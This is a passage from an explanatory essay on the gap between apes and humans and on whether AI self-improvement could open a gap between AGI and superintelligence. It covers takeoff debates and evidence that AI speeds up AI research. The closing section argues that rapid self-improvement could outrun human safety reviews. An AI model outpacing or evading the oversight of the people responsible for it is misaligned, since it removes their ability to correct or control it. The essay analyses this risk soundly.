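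Thomas Suddendorf added that the gap is wide partly because our closest relatives died out. It would have been much smaller some 40,000 years ago, when people shared the planet with Neanderthals. If chimpanzees and the other great apes die out, it will widen again even if people don't change. A gap between living species therefore can't show that evolution ever made a jump.

### How different is the human brain?

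The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way of counting neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Her group used it to estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, so people have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

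According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from the same group, the human brain fits every scaling rule found so far for primates. It has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. It stands out for its total number of neurons, which is higher than in any other primate.

The total number of neurons isn't a good guide to cognitive ability across all mammals, however. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

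The often-repeated figure of 86 billion neurons for humans is also uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that nobody can properly justify it, and gives a range of 61 to 99 billion. If chimpanzees have 28 billion, which is itself an estimate, humans would have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many. A difference of that size is no sign of a new kind of brain.

Having three times as many neurons as chimpanzees probably doesn't explain the whole mental difference between us and them. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies of the human cortex in which some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. Measurement error may account for some of that spread, but if much of it is real, people can have ordinary human language and thought despite a twofold difference in neurons.

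Penn and colleagues also doubt that a larger brain was enough. They argue that it is hard to make a neural network keep track of roles, such as who loves whom, and that the brain needed a new mechanism to do it. Their evidence came from the neural networks of 2008, and small transformers have since learned some analogies through ordinary training, as described earlier. But transformers have a mechanism called attention, which relates any token to any earlier one, and this may be the kind of mechanism Penn and colleagues had in mind.

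The answer depends partly on what we imagine giving the ape more of, as it did for quality superintelligence. A million chimpanzees with unlimited time would presumably never invent algebra. A chimpanzee with three times as many neurons and a human upbringing might learn some, but nobody can run that experiment.

### How much of the gap is culture?

A person who grew up alone would lack most of what makes people seem so different from apes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its success mainly to knowledge built up over generations, which no individual could work out in a lifetime. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate a fern called nardoo, as the local people did, but didn't follow the full local method of preparing it, which removes a toxin.

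The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), arguing that people learn some ways of thinking, including imitation and inferring what others think and feel, from other people, much as they learn to read. On her view, genes provide a more sociable temperament, extra attention to other people and stronger general learning.

A small improvement in learning from others can determine whether a group accumulates technology or loses it. Suppose each generation invents new techniques equal to 5% of those it already knows. If it also passes on 94% of the old ones, its stock shrinks by 1% a generation, and almost nothing is left after 1,000 generations. If it passes on 96%, the stock grows by 1% a generation and is about 21,000 times larger after the same period.

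Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for a difference between humans and other apes early in childhood. They gave the same physical and social tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards and comparing quantities, and the social tasks included copying a solution and following a gaze.

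| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | about 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | about 35% |

*Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (Bownds, 2007) reports the team's conclusion that people don't simply have more general intelligence than apes. The tie on physical tasks is less surprising given that the researchers chose an age at which children have roughly a chimpanzee's physical skills, as Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) reports. The children's lead on social tasks is more informative, but they had already spent two and a half years in human families. R. Allen Gardner, another commentator on Penn and colleagues, also objected that the testers were in full view, so their expectations could have influenced the results.

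Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes don't get the same benefit from it. Gardner's team raised chimpanzees in homelike conditions and taught them sign language. Their signing kept improving for five years, but more slowly than a child's. Some deaf children who grow up without a conventional language invent signs of their own, which suggests that they are born with something apes lack. But such children in Turkey did substantially worse than hearing children when Gentner and colleagues tested them on matching positions between two sets of boxes. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether symbol systems outside the head produced the discontinuity. These results suggest that symbol systems contributed, but that people were already better equipped to use them.

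### What the case implies for AI

In a short time by evolution's standards, apes with abilities like a chimpanzee's gave rise to a species that dominates the planet. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes it as the usual evidence that AI could also advance in a sudden jump. If modest changes to an ape's brain had such large effects, a modest improvement to an AI might too, and developers might get little notice.

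Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for what people later became good at. A trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay at length in 2021 without settling the disagreement.

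*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates two claims in Christiano's reply: that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and that developers will keep working on whatever makes AI more capable. A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* adds that for Yudkowsky's argument to work, simple, powerful changes must exist and developers must miss them.

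The example of passing on techniques supports part of Christiano's case. If a population goes from keeping 90% of its techniques to keeping 94%, it still loses them all eventually, so natural selection would barely favour the change. An engineer who measured retention directly would see the improvement and keep going. Aiming at the right target can therefore help people foresee a threshold and reach it sooner, but in this example technology would still take off only above 95%.

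Developers don't always aim at usefulness either. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and some reasoning ability came as a side effect, so AI development looks more like evolution than Christiano's picture suggests. For a while, developers also missed how much models improve when trained to reason at length. That improvement was important, but much smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee's achievements and ours.

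Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI training. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but culture let our ancestors pass on much more. AI training never had this limit, because the model keeps what it learns and is trained on text that people have accumulated over centuries. If culture caused most of the jump from ape to human, today's AI has already received much of the benefit. Pope's objection is weaker if the jump came mainly from better individual brains, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

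A single case is also weak evidence about how common such jumps are. Suppose that on one theory half of all modest improvements to a mind bring a huge jump in ability, and on another a tenth do. Seeing one jump favours the first theory by five to one. But if there is a 50% chance that neither theory applies to human evolution, and the jump was 30% likely in that case, the same observation favours the first theory by only two to one. We also notice this case because we are its result. Gorillas have more neurons than chimpanzees and never developed technology, but nobody cites them as evidence that extra neurons do little.

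The step from ape to human shows that a modest change to a mind can transform what a species achieves, so a small step beyond human-level AI could also have large effects. But the human case doesn't show that another such step is possible. If Deutsch is right that people can already understand anything that can be understood, our ancestors crossed the last threshold of that kind, and an AGI would be past it too.

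## Could self-improvement open a gap between AGI and superintelligence?

Self-improvement could open a gap quickly if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. AI already helps with AI research at the leading companies, but the public evidence can't show whether this help will compound. Even if it does, moving quickly from AGI to superintelligence wouldn't make them different kinds of system.

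### The argument and its weakest premise

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design an even better one, and so on. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into an argument with three premises in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

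| Premise | Main support |
|---|---|
| People will build human-level AI | Evolution produced human intelligence without planning it, so engineers should be able to as well |
| Human-level AI will lead to AI smarter than any person | Whatever method produces the first can probably be extended |
| AI smarter than any person will lead to superintelligence | Each system can design a better successor |

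Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, except where a disaster or a deliberate choice stops the process. The second premise looks stronger now than in 2010 because developers build language models by a method they can extend with more compute and better training recipes, and the models have kept improving.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. Good took this for granted. Suppose instead that people build an AI 10% more able than themselves, which builds one 5% more able than itself, which builds one 2.5% more able, and so on. Every system is smarter than its designer, as Good said it would be, but none is more than about 21% more able than the original human designers.

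Chalmers points out that a single self-amplifying ability, such as skill at AI research, would be enough for the thesis to hold if other abilities tend to rise with it. Systems as uneven as today's might not meet that condition, because they could become superb at research on training methods and stay mediocre at other tasks.

### How compounding works

A simple growth model makes the thesis more precise:

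Growth rate of A = r × A^k

A is an AI's ability to do AI research, set to 1 for the first AGI, and r is the proportional growth rate of A at that point. If k is zero, ability doubles at regular intervals. If k is positive, a more able system improves faster. Each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before, which is about 0.87 times as long for k = 0.2 and 1.15 times as long for k = −0.2. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

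| k | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | No limit |
| −0.2 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years | No limit |

If k stayed at 0.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. No physical system can do that, so k can't stay positive forever. But an intelligence explosion only requires k to stay positive until the system far exceeds human ability.

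Two opposing effects determine k. Better AI does more research, but the easiest improvements are made first, so each further improvement takes more work. Researchers also need compute to run experiments that show which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the computation used for research and experiments.

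Suppose research labour rises in proportion to A while this compute stays fixed. A tenfold gain in ability then makes research about 3.5 times as productive. Progress still speeds up if the remaining problems have become 2.2 times harder (k is about 0.2), but slows down if they have become 5.6 times harder (k is about −0.2). Fairly modest differences in difficulty therefore determine whether progress explodes or slows down, and nobody has measured this difficulty well for AI.

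More compute for experiments would raise k. Better AI can earn money to buy chips, but factories take years to build, so this part of the loop is slower. Some experiments also take time however clever the researcher is. If a method works only in large training runs, discovering that requires a large run. Ord, who has studied the mathematics of the most explosive cases, likewise says that an intelligence explosion depends on certain conditions.

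### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Self-improvement could probably open a gap between AGI and superintelligence, though it's hard to say how large. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their value.

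The best outside evidence is METR's November assessment of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equal to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

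The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable alternative analyses, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

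METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. This counts against Todd's suggestion in the spring that one unusually large training run might explain Claude Mythos's jump in ability. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and researchers reported only "signs of life" to METR.

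### How much must AI be helping?

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability grows through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half of that growth. If capability is now growing twice as fast but training compute is growing at the same rate as before, methods must be improving three times as fast. Better methods depend on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the growth of experiment compute hasn't sped up, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate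 to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain, but such reports have been too high before. In an earlier survey about Mythos, the average answer was a fourfold gain, and by Todd's account Greenblatt thought 1.6-fold was more realistic. If staff now exaggerate by the same factor, the true gain is about fivefold.

Tadepalli questions the assumption that growth in experiment compute hasn't sped up. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, since they need to test their ideas. Experiment compute is separate from the compute used for final training runs, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone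 raises it by 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In Cotra's example, a company that tripled its experiment compute would need three times the labour instead of nine times.

Better AI may still lead indirectly to extra compute, because the company buys or reassigns compute to make use of more productive researchers. But chips are in limited supply, and the company can reassign them only until none are left in other uses.

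### One step up or a loop?

nostalgebraist's explanation, that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic about a year after OpenAI, needs no feedback loop. nostalgebraist points out that nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024, because agents were still too weak. If the new training method had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the frontier should be moving at about four times its original rate, and it isn't.

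METR's account and nostalgebraist's could both be partly right. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Cotra thinks AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued, though METR's case for this rests largely on the redacted evidence.

In the growth model, a new training method raises r once, while a feedback loop keeps accelerating growth as A rises. A single doubling of the pace is consistent with either. Even a doubling caused entirely by AI wouldn't show that k is positive because, as Cotra explains, ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

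The present data are too sparse to separate these explanations, though a few more models could help. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate. Scores from internal models make that reading hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits METR's data quite well.

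As described earlier, OpenAI estimates the share of its staff's research tasks that agents complete unaided. This share measures automation rather than the pace of progress. Suppose a project consists of equal tasks done in sequence, and agents finish their share instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. If agents complete a quarter of the tasks, the project goes 1.3 times as fast, and if they complete half, it goes twice as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and may hand over the tasks that suit agents better. It could also be larger, because agents help with tasks they can't finish alone. So even an exact completion rate wouldn't be enough to work out how much faster a company's models are improving.

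### The case for slower growth

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing reasoning tests, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that speeding up one part of a system shifts the bottleneck to another. He observes that science already improves its own tools, yet exponentially growing effort has produced roughly linear progress. He also thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little.

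His point about bottlenecks is sound, and experiment compute is a plausible example. The record of science is less clear, because whether progress is "linear" depends on how it is measured. Nicholas Bloom and fellow economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took over 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Effort had doubled about four times while density doubled about twenty times. If the research workforce had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have sped up even though the problems got harder. Chips didn't do the research, but AI increasingly can, which removes one reason why earlier technologies never led to runaway improvement. Still, AI research may get harder much faster than chip design did.

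Timing estimates depend heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra notes that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In the spring, before METR's assessment, Todd thought existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years even without an acceleration, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two years.

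METR's findings have since led some people to expect earlier dates. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

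Self-improvement requires research work that is easy to improve with reinforcement learning and work that is hard to improve this way. Newsroom America gives choosing research directions as an example of the hard kind. If people still have to make those choices, they could limit self-improvement even when agents write all the code. Slow organisational change is a weaker reason to doubt that a gap could open, because an AI company can reorganise its own research long before hospitals or governments adopt the results. A wide gap in ability could therefore open inside a laboratory while life outside changed slowly.

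### Does a faster route lead to a different kind of system?

If superintelligence is ten doublings of research ability beyond AGI, it arrives after about 6, 10 or 20 years in the table above, depending on k. The resulting systems could be identical in all three cases. A positive k shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence, but it doesn't show whether more of the same ability, speed or resources would turn AGI into superintelligence.

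Self-improvement could produce a difference in kind if it led to a design that could solve problems no AGI could solve just by being made larger. The difference would then come from the design, which slower research might also find. The growth model can't predict such a discovery because it represents every gain as an increase in a single quantity.

Speed matters more for the people who oversee these systems. With k = 0.2 and a first doubling of one year, the tenth doubling takes about 15 weeks. If a six-month safety review began at that point, the company would have a successor more than twice as able before the review finished.
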